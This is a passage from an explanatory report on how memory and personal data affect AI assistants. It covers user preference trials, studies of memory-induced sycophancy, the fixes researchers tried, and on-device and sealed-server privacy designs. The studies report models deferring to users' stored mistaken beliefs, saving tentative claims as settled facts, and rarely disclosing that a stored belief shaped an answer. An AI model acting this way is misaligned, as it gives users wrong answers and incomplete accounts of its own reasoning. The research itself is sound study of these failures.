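*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) compared memory with no memory at all, which the Kyoto trial couldn't do. Its 87 participants had ChatGPT write a profile of them and list 100 of their recent requests. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month. For each request, the researchers retrieved nine memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write one answer with them and one without. The participant who made the request saw both answers side by side and chose the one they would rather receive.

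The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to use the memories. With the cautious version, the model could use them only when they would meaningfully improve the answer, and with the stronger version, it was asked to use them whenever possible.

| Condition | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious instructions | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
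| Ordinary instructions | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Pushy instructions | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary instructions | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary instructions | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary instructions | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

With ordinary instructions, memory made no clear difference overall, and the more the instructions encouraged its use, the less people liked the result. The model mattered more than the instructions. People preferred answers with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but strongly preferred Gemini's answers without it. All three received the same kind of data, so the differences must come from how they used it. The samples were small, and when ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

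From each person's 100 requests, the researchers kept the 15 for which memory changed the answer most. Across all requests, the two answers would differ less, and "about the same" would probably be a more common verdict. But the researchers had also excluded requests that depended on an earlier conversation, which removed unfinished tasks, where memory has its clearest use.

Presentation also influenced the choices. The best predictors of a preference for the answer with memory were its extra headings and greater length. People were also more likely to prefer it when it used relevant memories, and less likely when it made unjustified assumptions about them. Part of any apparent benefit of memory may therefore come from longer, tidier answers, as part of the benefit of tuning did in PRISM-X.

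Automated judges chose answers that used memory much more often than people did. For pairs where participants had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, chose it 67% of the time, and a widely available reward model chose it 81% of the time when it could see the memories. Many memory benchmarks, including LUNAR, use a language model to score answers, so they may overstate how much people value personalisation.

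### Data that people couldn't have typed

In these studies, the assistant mostly remembered things that people had told it and could have told it again. Wearable devices can provide data that people may not know themselves, such as how well they slept or how their heart rate has changed. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 30 adults a smart ring and a stress-management chatbot that used the ring's readings. Another 30 used a chatbot that remembered only earlier conversations. Both groups had sessions every other day for four weeks.

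Of the people with the ring, 44.4% praised the personalisation, compared with 14.3% of the other group. Their scores on a standard stress questionnaire fell by 14.2%, compared with 3.6% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shimgekar and colleagues didn't assign people at random. The groups answered different flyers, one of which advertised the chance to try a ring, so that group may have attracted people keen on tracking their health. The study gives some evidence that this kind of data helps more than a longer chat history, but it would take a randomised trial to show it.

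### No public test from the companies

Companies routinely run A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare what they do. An assistant company could turn memory off for a random group of users for several months, then compare how often each group came back, how they rated answers and how much they had to retype. A third group, whose assistant had only a short profile written by the user, would let the company measure what the longer history adds. Researchers at Alibaba, Netflix and Spotify have published experiments on personalised recommendations, but no assistant company appears to have published one on memory.

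OpenAI's released results only compare one memory system with another. An assistant company ran the DeepMind trial, but with paid volunteers and a chatbot built for the experiment, and the researchers told participants afterwards that its behaviour didn't reflect commercial products. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may well have run their own tests and found large benefits, since their products handle many more kinds of request than relationship advice and diaries. Without published results, outsiders can't check whether memory makes people more satisfied or leads them to come back more often.

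## When memory makes answers worse

In the trials with real users, memory barely changed average satisfaction. That average could hide losses as well as gains, because people may not notice when stored information about them leads an assistant to a wrong answer. To look for losses, researchers ask a model questions with known answers and check whether it does worse when it has the user's memories.

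Researchers have found that memory can cause two kinds of error. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model agrees with a user's stored opinion even when the evidence contradicts it. In irrelevant personalisation, the model applies a stored fact or preference to an unrelated request.

### The same questions with and without memory

Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, ran the most direct test of sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) used 198 doctoral-level science questions, 200 medical questions and 200 two-option moral dilemmas. For each question or dilemma, a language model invented a mistaken view that would lead to a wrong answer. Two models then acted out a conversation in which the user asserted that view and the assistant politely corrected it.

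The researchers asked a model the original question on its own, then after the full conversation, then with notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from the conversation. They tested three such systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which developers can add to their own assistants. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly at first but then got wrong by choosing the option the user's mistake pointed to.

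| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine: accuracy | Sycophancy rate | Moral dilemmas: accuracy | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 87.9% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 87.9% | 1.1% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 3.5% | 55.7% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 2.6% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |

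The notes lowered accuracy by about two points in science and medicine, and by between 16 and 39 points on the moral dilemmas, where random guessing would score 50%. The results for the other four models were similar. On the moral dilemmas, the sycophancy rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 1.6% with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0's notes, while that of the open model Kimi K2.5 was 16.2% and 69.8%. The notes made no difference on a set of mathematics questions, which GPT-5.2 answered almost perfectly.

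Some of the "mistakes" behind the large moral result are defensible. In one dilemma, a bully demands lunch money from Sam and his classmates, and the correct answer is to stand up to the bully rather than run out of the room. Although the questions come from a collection that left out controversial norms, a model that moves towards the user's view here has not clearly harmed the user. The science and medicine figures are a clearer measure of harm, and they are much smaller.

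### How a corrected mistake becomes a stored fact

One medical question asks which lifestyle factors do not distort comparisons between the health of vegetarians and meat-eaters. In the conversation, the user says that smoking habits are similar in both groups. The assistant replies that they often differ, so studies have to account for them.

Mem0 then extracts its notes. *Sycophancy is a design choice*, a reply from Zep, whose system Writer tested, quotes Mem0's instruction to take memories only from the user's messages. The note therefore omits the assistant's correction and records that the user "believes smoking habits are generally similar across dietary groups". When the question comes up later, the model reads this note with nothing to contradict it and changes a right answer to a wrong one. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the note with a short summary of what both the user and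 the assistant had said, the model kept the right answer.

Other results support this account. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas was almost the same whether the assistant had agreed with the user (43.7%) or firmly disagreed (42.1%). With Zep, which stores both sides of a conversation, the rate was 24.8% after agreement and 15.7% after firm disagreement. If the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, because the correction was then in the user's own words.

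The length of the notes matters less than what they leave out. Bensal and colleagues tested summaries of many lengths, and the sycophancy rate stayed roughly the same, always below the rate with extracted notes.

How the text is presented also matters. In a further test on the moral dilemmas, the rate was 31.2% with extracted notes. It fell to 21.4% when the whole conversation replaced the notes under the heading "Available memories", and to 20.0% when the notes were kept but presented as an earlier conversation. Models seem to give extra weight to text labelled as memory, so missing corrections are only part of the cause.

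Giving an assistant the full transcript doesn't help if nobody in it corrected the user's mistake. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models factual questions after dialogues that contained a misleading memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, answered 74.3% correctly with no memory, 61.7% with the full dialogue and between 56.3% and 63.4% with seven different memory systems. The researchers also traced an older, smaller model's errors with three of the systems. About 61% came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory, so better search alone would not have prevented them.

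Some assistants write their own notes, and these can sound more certain than the user did. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-source personal assistants, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In 38.8% of runs, the assistant saved a claim as a settled preference, fact or procedure when the user had put it less firmly, and in 25.0% the note didn't mention that the claim came from the user. One user insisted that people should never throw belongings away and should catalogue everything instead. In a new chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client, without mentioning the method, and the assistant wrote one that told the client to catalogue every item.

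### Mistaken beliefs in financial analysis

Writer's other study covers work in which a wrong answer could cost money. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions about company filings. For each question, they wrote a plausible user belief or preference that pointed away from the right answer. They put it either in the prompt or in the result of a tool that looks up the user's memories. The table shows the accuracy of three models.

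| Model | No information about the user | Neutral text added | Misleading belief in the prompt | Misleading belief from a memory tool | Belief in the prompt, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 83% | 49% | 79% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 24% | 39% | 61% |

Neutral text lowered accuracy only slightly, so the content of the belief caused most of the loss. Openly challenging the model's answer was often less harmful. When a user told GPT-5.2 that its answer was wrong and proposed another, its accuracy stayed at 87%.

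The models seldom told the user that the belief had influenced their answers. In a harder version, they had to find the documents themselves and received the belief from the memory tool. GPT-5.2 failed to mention the belief's influence in 95% of its wrong answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed to mention it in all of its own. A user who has forgotten telling the assistant something would have no reason to doubt the answer.

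The researchers tailored every belief to contradict the right answer, so the test shows how badly a wrong memory can distort an analysis but not how often that happens at work.

### Memories applied where they don't belong

A stored detail can also do harm when it is true, though the sign for his home town that Willison found in a picture of his dog was harmless. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could keep memories out of unrelated topics. Each model received a request and a list of about ten memories. In 200 cases the memories were irrelevant to the request, in another 200 they contained beliefs that should not have affected an objective answer, and in 100 the model needed a memory to answer well.

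| Model | Let an unrelated memory affect the answer | Deferred to a stored belief | Failed to make full use of a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Memories about the user's education affected answers to health questions especially often. The figures do not estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, and for the first two columns they counted a case as a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong. The table is more useful for comparing models. GPT-5.2 was best at keeping out unrelated memories but missed many of the helpful ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never missed a helpful one. Across all 18 models, how well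 a model used helpful memories was only weakly related to its other failures, so a model could in principle do well at both.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, compared models with people on their benchmark, RPEval, which pairs everyday requests with preferences. The task is to judge whether each preference should decide the answer, contribute to it or play no part. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time, GPT-4.1 28% and GPT-5 12%. When there were several preferences, people classified all of them correctly in 73% of cases, while none of the four models exceeded 6%. All four models had instructions to check whether each preference applied.

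In one example, the user asks for audio to help them sleep, and the memory system retrieves their preference for music with a strong rhythm, because both concern listening. The assistant then recommends fast tracks. Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences because they attend more closely to everything in the prompt. Their results don't clearly support this, since the smallest model they tested did worst, at 6%.

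### Whether newer models avoid the problem

The models in most of these studies are no longer the best available. Mao and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a dubious claim in one chat and then asked three neutral questions in a new one. The assistant could carry the claim into the new chat only by writing it down. A second model judged whether the later answers relied on the claim.

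GPT-6 Sol failed in 15.2% of runs with Hermes-Agent and 12.7% with OpenClaw, compared with 70.8% and 53.5% for GPT-5.5. In the same order, GLM-5.3 failed in 23.9% and 22.4% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 16.0% and 10.5%.

Saving the claim still made failure more likely. The four newest models failed in 40.8% of runs when the assistant had saved the claim and 16.8% when it hadn't. For their predecessors, the rates were 75.9% and 47.3%. Mao and colleagues emphasise that the ratio between the two rates has grown from 1.6 to 2.4, but the difference has narrowed from about 29 percentage points to 24. The newer models also save such claims less often, in 10% to 30% of runs. If they save the claim in a fifth of runs, saving it adds about five percentage points to the overall failure rate.

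The assistants chose what to save, so the saved claims may have been the more persuasive ones. Comparing runs of the same task reduces that problem, and the gap across all sixteen models was still 28 points. Answers also matched the claim 16.8% of the time when nothing had carried it over, perhaps because of how the questions were worded.

### What the fixes recover

Researchers have tried changing what the system writes down, what it retrieves and how the model treats what it reads. The table gives the error rate before and after each fix, and the effect on useful memories where the researchers measured it.

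| Fix | Error rate | Useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken (Bensal and colleagues) | 41.0% → 26.5% | Correct recall 73.6% → 72.6% |
| Store the assistant's side as well (Bensal and colleagues) | 41.0% → 20.3% | Correct recall 73.6% → 75.2% |
| Store a summary of both sides (Bensal and colleagues) | 41.0% → 12.8% | Correct recall 73.6% → 75.7% |
| Firmly instruct the assistant not to save such claims (Mao and colleagues, Hermes-Agent) | 35.3% → 29.3% | Not measured |
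| Retrieve only memories very similar to the request (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 88% → 14% | Full use of helpful memories 80% → 3% |
| Have a second model select the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Unrelated memories 50% → 31%, deference almost unchanged | Full use of helpful memories 81% → 73% |

Storing both sides of the conversation works best because it removes errors without making the system forget. But the summaries brought accuracy on the moral dilemmas back only to 83.0%, compared with 94.8% for the question alone. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend either version as it stands. They included the assistant's messages by relabeling them as the user's, which produced notes saying that the user held conflicting views. Their summaries also can't be updated, so contradictions would build up over a long history.

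Filtering what the assistant saves also helps. The firm instruction brought failures to about the same level as when the assistant had saved nothing (30.0%), but a milder warning had little effect. Users can also help afterwards by asking the assistant to correct or delete its note, which lowered failures on related questions from 36.3% to 30.3% over two turns of conversation. Only taking the claim back lowered them to 33.6%.

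Filtering just before the model answers recovers less. In the finance test, a second model removed misleading beliefs from the prompt, and GPT-5.2 regained 18 of the 38 points it had lost. The filter missed some of the beliefs because they were highly technical.

General warnings often make some answers worse. When Xiang and colleagues reminded DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, it gained 31.6 points on conflicts between memory and evidence when given the full dialogue. But it lost between 13 and 21 points on requests that called for personalisation. Asking "Are you sure?" made most answers worse.

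Feng and colleagues tried to have the model judge relevance before using a memory. Their method, RP-Reasoner, lists several things the user might mean and compares them using

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The last term is how likely the user is to want something, given their record. The term before it is how likely they would be to phrase the request that way if they wanted it. Suppose a fan of rhythmic music has a 0.7 chance of wanting it and a 0.3 chance of wanting something calm. The probability that they would ask for help sleeping is 0.02 if they wanted rhythmic music and 0.3 if they wanted calm music. Multiplying the two terms gives 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for rhythmic music and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for calm music, so calm music is more than six times as likely to be right. In practice, the method has a language model rank the options on each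 term and picks the one with the best combined rank.

On RPEval, RP-Reasoner raised the share of preferences handled correctly from 40% to 52%. Feng and colleagues also report that it resolved about 80% of the bad cases from a commercial assistant. On those cases, though, an ordinary prompt already handled 55% of preferences correctly, compared with 83% for RP-Reasoner.

### Planted mistakes and real products

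Almost all of these tests involve planting a mistake or an irrelevant detail, then asking a question whose answer it could spoil. Real chats contain fewer of these traps. Reviewers recruited by Bensal and colleagues rated 90% of the science conversations at least partly realistic, close to the 94% for real chats, but they rarely rated the science conversations very realistic.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, avoided the problem by collecting two weeks of ordinary chats from 38 American students. They asked models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a memory profile drawn from those chats. With the profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45% more likely to tell users they had done nothing wrong, Claude Sonnet 4 was 33% more likely and GPT-4.1 Mini was 16% more likely. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. So memory can increase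 agreement without planted mistakes, though the increase varies greatly between models. More agreement is not always an error, since some users will have been in the right.

Zep, which has a commercial interest, objects that Writer set up the test unfairly. Its reply mainly concerns an earlier workshop version of *Recalling Too Well*, in which the model had to answer "based solely on the evidence in the memories" and the simulated assistant often agreed with the user's mistakes. The later version largely fixes these serious faults. Its prompt lists the memories without telling the model to rely on them, and its standard assistant corrects the user. The sycophancy rate with Zep's system was still 18.1%, about three times the rate with the full conversation.

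Zep also points out that developers normally use memories alongside the live conversation, not in place of it. That is a fair criticism of a comparison with the full conversation. But someone who opens a new chat a week later has no live conversation, so the proper baseline is the question alone.

These studies gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic notes in a standard format. None tested the memory features that people use in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. OpenAI's current summaries may behave more like Writer's than like Mem0's notes, but OpenAI's published results don't show whether they do.

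### Net value

A recall test measures the gross gain from memory, meaning how much it helps when a request needs it. The net value also counts the requests that it spoils:

net value = (share of requests helped × average help) − (share of requests harmed × average harm)

Writer's results allow a rough estimate of how often the user must be right for stored views to improve accuracy. On the moral dilemmas, when the user's view was correct, Mem0's notes led GPT-5.2 to fix 87% of its wrong answers. But the model got only 5.2% of the dilemmas wrong on its own, so accuracy rose by only about 4.5 points. When the user's view was mistaken, accuracy fell by 39 points. The notes therefore improve accuracy only if the user is right at least 90% of the time. In science and medicine, the gain is about 4.6 points and the loss 2.2, so the user needs to be right only a third of the time. These estimates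 overstate the benefit of memory, because the correct views almost gave away the answers, and they assume that a correct note never makes a right answer wrong.

The break-even point depends on what the model already knows. It is high for the moral dilemmas because the model did well without memory, and it will be higher still for simple facts about the world. It is lower for facts such as a nut allergy or a shoe size, which the model can't otherwise know and the user nearly always gets right. Memory is most likely to help overall if it stores facts of that kind, records opinions as opinions along with any corrections, and is used only for requests that need it. A short profile that the user writes would probably meet at least the first condition, since few people would include their misconceptions.

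## Tasks that need mail, calendars and files, and whether the data can stay on the device

A user's mail, calendar and files contain many facts that a model can't otherwise know. An assistant can't give someone a hotel confirmation number without the email that contains it, or move a meeting without seeing when the user is free. In the trials of memory, personal data made answers a little better or worse, but these requests can't be completed without it.

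Users could find an email without help, so the fair baseline is a person searching their own inbox. Giving an assistant access saves that person anywhere from a few seconds to an hour, depending on how many apps the task involves.

### What the assistants can connect to

Gemini can connect to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Google Search through a feature called Personal Intelligence. Woodward announced it for users in the United States in January 2026, and Android Authority reports that it started with paying subscribers. According to Fortune (2026), the feature is off by default, and Gemini uses the connected apps only when it determines that they will help. Fortune also warns that anyone who breaks into such an account could reach information from several services at once.

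Apple announced a rebuilt Siri in June (Apple, 2026) and released it with the iPhone's new software in September. *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* (Ahmed, 2026) confirms that the released version can read messages and email. It also searches photos, as well as other companies' apps if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, Apple's search index. Apple's examples include finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message. Siri can also see what is on the screen and act inside apps, for instance by adding a recipe to the user's notes. Apple did not release the new Siri on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, or on any of its devices in China.

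ChatGPT and Claude reach personal data through other companies' services. By 2025, users of both could link Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, one service at a time. Viticci (2026), a heavy user of AI agents, argues in the review *iOS and iPadOS 27* that Siri has an advantage no rival can match because it is built into the phone, has access to the user's personal context and can act in the apps people already use.

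### How often they succeed

Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, reports that the technology writer David Pogue informally tested 125 requests on the new Siri and was impressed. Researchers have built more systematic tests with invented users, since real mailboxes are too private to share.

| Test | What the model could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P-ContextBench, October 2026 | Messages and calendars of 100 invented people | 75.5% of answers right for the strongest model, 48% to 62% for cheaper ones |
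| MyPCBench, June 2026 | A desktop computer with 17 simulated web apps, all set up for one user | 55.4% of 184 tasks for the best model |
| HippoCamp, April 2026 | More than 2,000 files on three simulated personal computers | 48.3% on questions about what the user is like, for the best system |
| Can Agents Work for Everyone?, October 2026 | Phone apps whose screens differ from user to user | 50.0% of tasks, averaged over six agents |

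*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) based its tasks on real requests from people who use a personal agent, and filled the accounts with data about the life of Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model to complete more than half of the tasks. Anthropic has since released newer models, which would probably do better. Failures were most common on long tasks that involved many apps.

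Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) made *P-ContextBench* hard by never stating the facts outright. An illness might appear only as pharmacy trips and small prescription payments, spread over several messages and calendar entries. Some questions require the model to notice that a fact has changed. Others are requests that conflict with something in the record. For example, when a user with diabetes asks the assistant to buy chocolate, it has to choose between buying it, warning the user and suggesting something else.

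Models often found the right evidence but used only part of it, as the diary companion Luke did with its users' past messages. In 81% of the failures on changing facts, the answer left out something that was currently true. The models were also inconsistent, which makes them hard to trust with tasks like booking a flight. The strongest one answered 75.5% of questions correctly on average, but got only 34.7% right in all three attempts.

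Without the messages and files, a model would lack the information to answer most of these questions, so nearly all of the score is a gain from access. Failures offset some of that gain, though, since moving a meeting to the wrong day is worse than leaving the user to move it.

Personal content also makes tasks harder for agents. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), all six phone agents reached fewer of their intermediate goals on screens that depended on the user's own data, by an average of 12.1 percentage points. Their success rate also ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% depending on the invented user.

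### Which tasks need the company to keep anything

All of these tasks need access when the user asks. Far fewer need the assistant's maker to store anything afterwards.

| Task | Data the assistant must read | What has to remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Find a hotel confirmation number | One email | Nothing new, since the mail service already has the email |
| Move a meeting | The user's calendar and the other people's free times | The changed calendar entry |
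| Draft a reply in the user's usual tone | Earlier messages to the same person | Nothing new |
| Warn the user if a flight is late | The flight number | The number and the instruction, until the plane lands |
| Continue planning a half-finished trip | The earlier chat | The plan so far |
| Describe a routine from months of messages | The messages | Nothing new, though a saved summary avoids rereading them |

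Searching a large mailbox quickly requires an index built in advance, and that index is itself a store of personal data. The index doesn't have to be on the assistant company's servers. Apple keeps its Spotlight index on the device, and an assistant connected to Gmail can use Gmail's own search. Notes about an unfinished trip could also be on the phone. The Siri app, however, stores past conversations in iCloud, Apple's online storage, so that users can continue them on another device.

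Another reason for companies to keep data is to train better models. Google uses filtered prompts and responses from Gemini's Personal Intelligence for training, as described in the opening section. Apple said in its June 2026 account of its models that it does not train on users' private data or interactions, yet it still offers the mail and calendar features. An assistant can therefore read users' mail without being trained on it, although such training might improve the results.

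Even an assistant that stores no personal data has to read it somewhere. The model can run on the user's device, on a sealed server that deletes everything after answering, or on an ordinary server that receives only an edited version of the request.

### A small model on the device

Phone keyboards learned from private data on the device long before assistants did. A keyboard can store the names and slang its owner types without sending them anywhere. Google went further with its Gboard keyboard, using a method called federated learning. Each phone adjusted a small word-prediction model to its owner's typing and sent back only the adjustments, which a server averaged into a better model for everybody. In 2018, Google's researchers reported that a model trained this way predicted the next word better than one trained on a server, because the phones held text much closer to what people type.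 That gain came from many people's typing, so it doesn't show how much a keyboard improves by learning one person's habits. The adjustments can also reveal something about the typing behind them unless the company adds further protection.

An assistant on the phone works in four steps:

1. The software searches the phone's index for messages, events or files that match the request.
2. It puts the best matches into the prompt of a model stored on the phone.
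3. The model writes an answer or chooses an action, such as changing a calendar entry.
4. The phone carries out the action. Data leaves only if the task requires it, for instance to look up a flight.

Phones have too little memory for the best models. The smaller of Apple's two on-device models has 3 billion parameters. The larger has 20 billion, which the phone keeps in storage, loading only 1 to 4 billion at a time. This larger model runs only on Apple's more powerful devices, and Apple mainly advertises it for expressive voices and dictation.

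Apple's human graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of prompts and the predecessor on 23.3%. Apple gives no figure for how the new model compares with a large cloud model. It says it sends complex reasoning and tasks that involve using tools to its most capable server model, and rescheduling a meeting involves using tools.

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models small enough for personal computers with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on more than a million questions. For ordinary chat, a small model succeeded if a language model judged its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The other questions had known answers.

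| Type of question | Best single small model | Best of three cloud models, chosen for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 88.9% | 100% |
| Everyday reasoning, including mathematics and science | 64.9% | 82.9% |
| Multiple-choice tests of knowledge | 80.4% | 87.4% |
| Graduate-level questions | 51.5% | 66.5% |

The study's headline figure, that small models can handle 88.7% of chat and reasoning questions, counts a question as handled if any of the 20-odd models gets it right. Users can't know in advance which model that will be. The best single model handled 71.3%, up from 23.2% for the best one in 2023. The chat figure is also uncertain, since another part of the study reports a 78.2% success rate for the best small models.

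The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, needs a computer with a lot of memory, such as a top-of-the-range Apple desktop with 128 gigabytes. Results were far worse on an iPhone 16 Pro, which has 8 gigabytes. The models that fitted answered 28.5% to 42.5% of questions correctly and took 29 to 93 seconds for each. The most heavily compressed version of one 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.0% on the iPhone and 44.5% on the desktop, so the phone accounts for only part of the loss and the size of the model matters more. Phones and small models have improved since these tests, but so have cloud models.

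The gap is wider for tasks with many steps. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model with Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper cloud models. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, which involved looking up and changing records with a fixed set of tools, the small model completed 49.3% and Gemini 88.7%. On 115 online-shopping tasks, the figures were 37.7% and 59.6%. On 20 open-ended research tasks, the small model completed one and Gemini about half. The best cloud models would presumably be further ahead.

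Looking up a single fact should be much easier for a small model. When a user wants a confirmation number, the phone's index does most of the searching, and the model only has to read a short email and copy out the code. If so, a phone could handle the simplest requests alone but would need help with those that require planning.

### A sealed server that deletes the data

Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute let a phone borrow a large model while preventing the company from reading the data. Google introduced its system in November 2025. 9to5Google quotes its reason, which is that anticipating a user's needs sometimes takes computing power "beyond what's possible with on-device processing". A request goes through these steps:

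1. The phone gathers the messages or events that the request needs.
2. Before connecting, the system checks technical evidence about the server's hardware and software to make sure nobody has tampered with it. SiliconANGLE (2025) calls this technique attestation.
3. The phone encrypts the data and sends it through relays that hide its network address. According to InfoQ (2025), other companies run Google's relays, so that Google can't link a question to the user's connection.
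4. The server processes the data in a protected part of the hardware, closed off from the machine's operator.
5. The phone receives the answer. In Apple's system, the server stores nothing.

Google's *Private AI Compute* promises that the data is accessible only to the user and "not even Google". Users have to take much of this on trust. TechInformed reports that an outside auditor checked Google's initial design, and Apple invites outside experts to inspect its system. An audit shows only that a design was sound when it was checked, so attestation is meant to check the servers each time a phone connects.

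Unlike a phone, a sealed server can run a model of any size, so sealing it need not lower the quality of the answers. Google says its system gives phones access to its most capable Gemini models. Neither company has published a comparison of the same tasks on sealed and ordinary servers, so there is no direct measure of any loss in quality.

The quality depends on the model the company chooses. Apple's graders preferred its main server model to the 2025 version on 64.7% of prompts, and preferred the 2025 version on 8.7%. A larger model, which runs on a sealed system in Google's data centres, raised overall satisfaction by roughly another 10%. Apple's models build on Google's Gemini technology, according to a joint statement from the two companies (Google, 2026). Viticci nevertheless finds them well behind the leading AI companies' models, and would still use ChatGPT for anything harder than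 a simple factual question.

He still judged Siri favourably overall, largely because it can reach his data and apps. This is one reviewer's opinion, but it makes sense for these tasks. Even a mediocre model can find a hotel booking if it can open the inbox, and no model can find it without that access.

Google's early uses for the sealed system were modest. It improved the timing of suggestions from Magic Cue, a Pixel phone feature that offers information before the user asks for it, and let the phones' Recorder app summarise transcripts in more languages. Magic Cue still uses Gemini Nano, the small model on the phone, as well. If Google trains on prompts and responses from Personal Intelligence, even filtered ones, that feature can't follow the same rules as Private AI Compute. Google therefore reads personal data under two sets of rules, and users may not know which applies to a given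 feature.

### Editing the request before a remote model sees it

A third approach still uses the most capable remote models but limits the data they receive. The simplest version is routing, in which the device answers easy requests and sends hard ones to the cloud. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of requests with four small models on a desktop computer and a large one in a data centre, and found that perfect routing could keep 80.7% of requests local. The rest would go to the cloud in full, including many of the multi-step tasks that use mail and calendars.

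Other systems remove personal details from the text before sending it. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much can be removed before answers get worse. They took 315 real chat messages, each with at least three kinds of personal detail, such as names, places or email addresses. They could keep each detail ("New York"), make it vaguer ("a city in the U.S.") or replace it with a label. Starting from the most heavily edited version of each message, they restored details step by step until GPT-4o judged the answer no worse than the answer to the original. They put the real details back into the answer before GPT-4o judged it, as software on the user's device could.

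| Model answering the message | Details deleted | Details made vaguer | Details kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

More capable models generally needed less of the personal detail. This counts against the idea that a better assistant needs to be told more, at least for details that people include in passing. Deletion also protected the details, since two other language models could reconstruct only 5% to 8% of them from the remaining text.

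The method can't protect anyone directly, because it judges each edited version against the answer to the full message, so the remote model must already have seen that message. Leysen and colleagues' search for the smallest useful viewing history had the same problem. A practical system would have to predict which details the answer needs. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to do this, most shared more than necessary, often making a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it.

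Tasks that use tools are harder to edit, because the details are often what the tools work on. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user, Alice, who has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent. Their system, PAAC, handles the request in four steps:

1. A small model on the device marks the private values, and ordinary software replaces each with a placeholder that names its type, such as BALANCE or RENT. The list of real values stays on the device.
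2. The cloud model reads the edited request and plans the next action, which here is to subtract RENT from BALANCE.
3. The device puts the real values back and does the subtraction.
4. The small model summarises the result, the software masks any new private values, and the summary goes to the cloud model for the next step.

Placeholders work better than false values. If a system replaced the real amounts with $1,500 and $980, the cloud model might do the subtraction itself and report $520, when the right answer is $234.

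The table gives results for the airline tasks, averaged over three runs. The last column shows what share of the private details still reached the cloud under the strictest rules.

| System | No masking | Names, emails, dates and similar masked | Products and search results masked too | Details that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 49.3% | 49.3% | 46.0% | Not relevant on the device |
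| Gemini 3 Flash with a standard masking tool | 88.7% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 49.9% |
| PAAC, with Gemini 3 Flash in the cloud | 84.7% | 64.7% | 64.0% | 15.7% |

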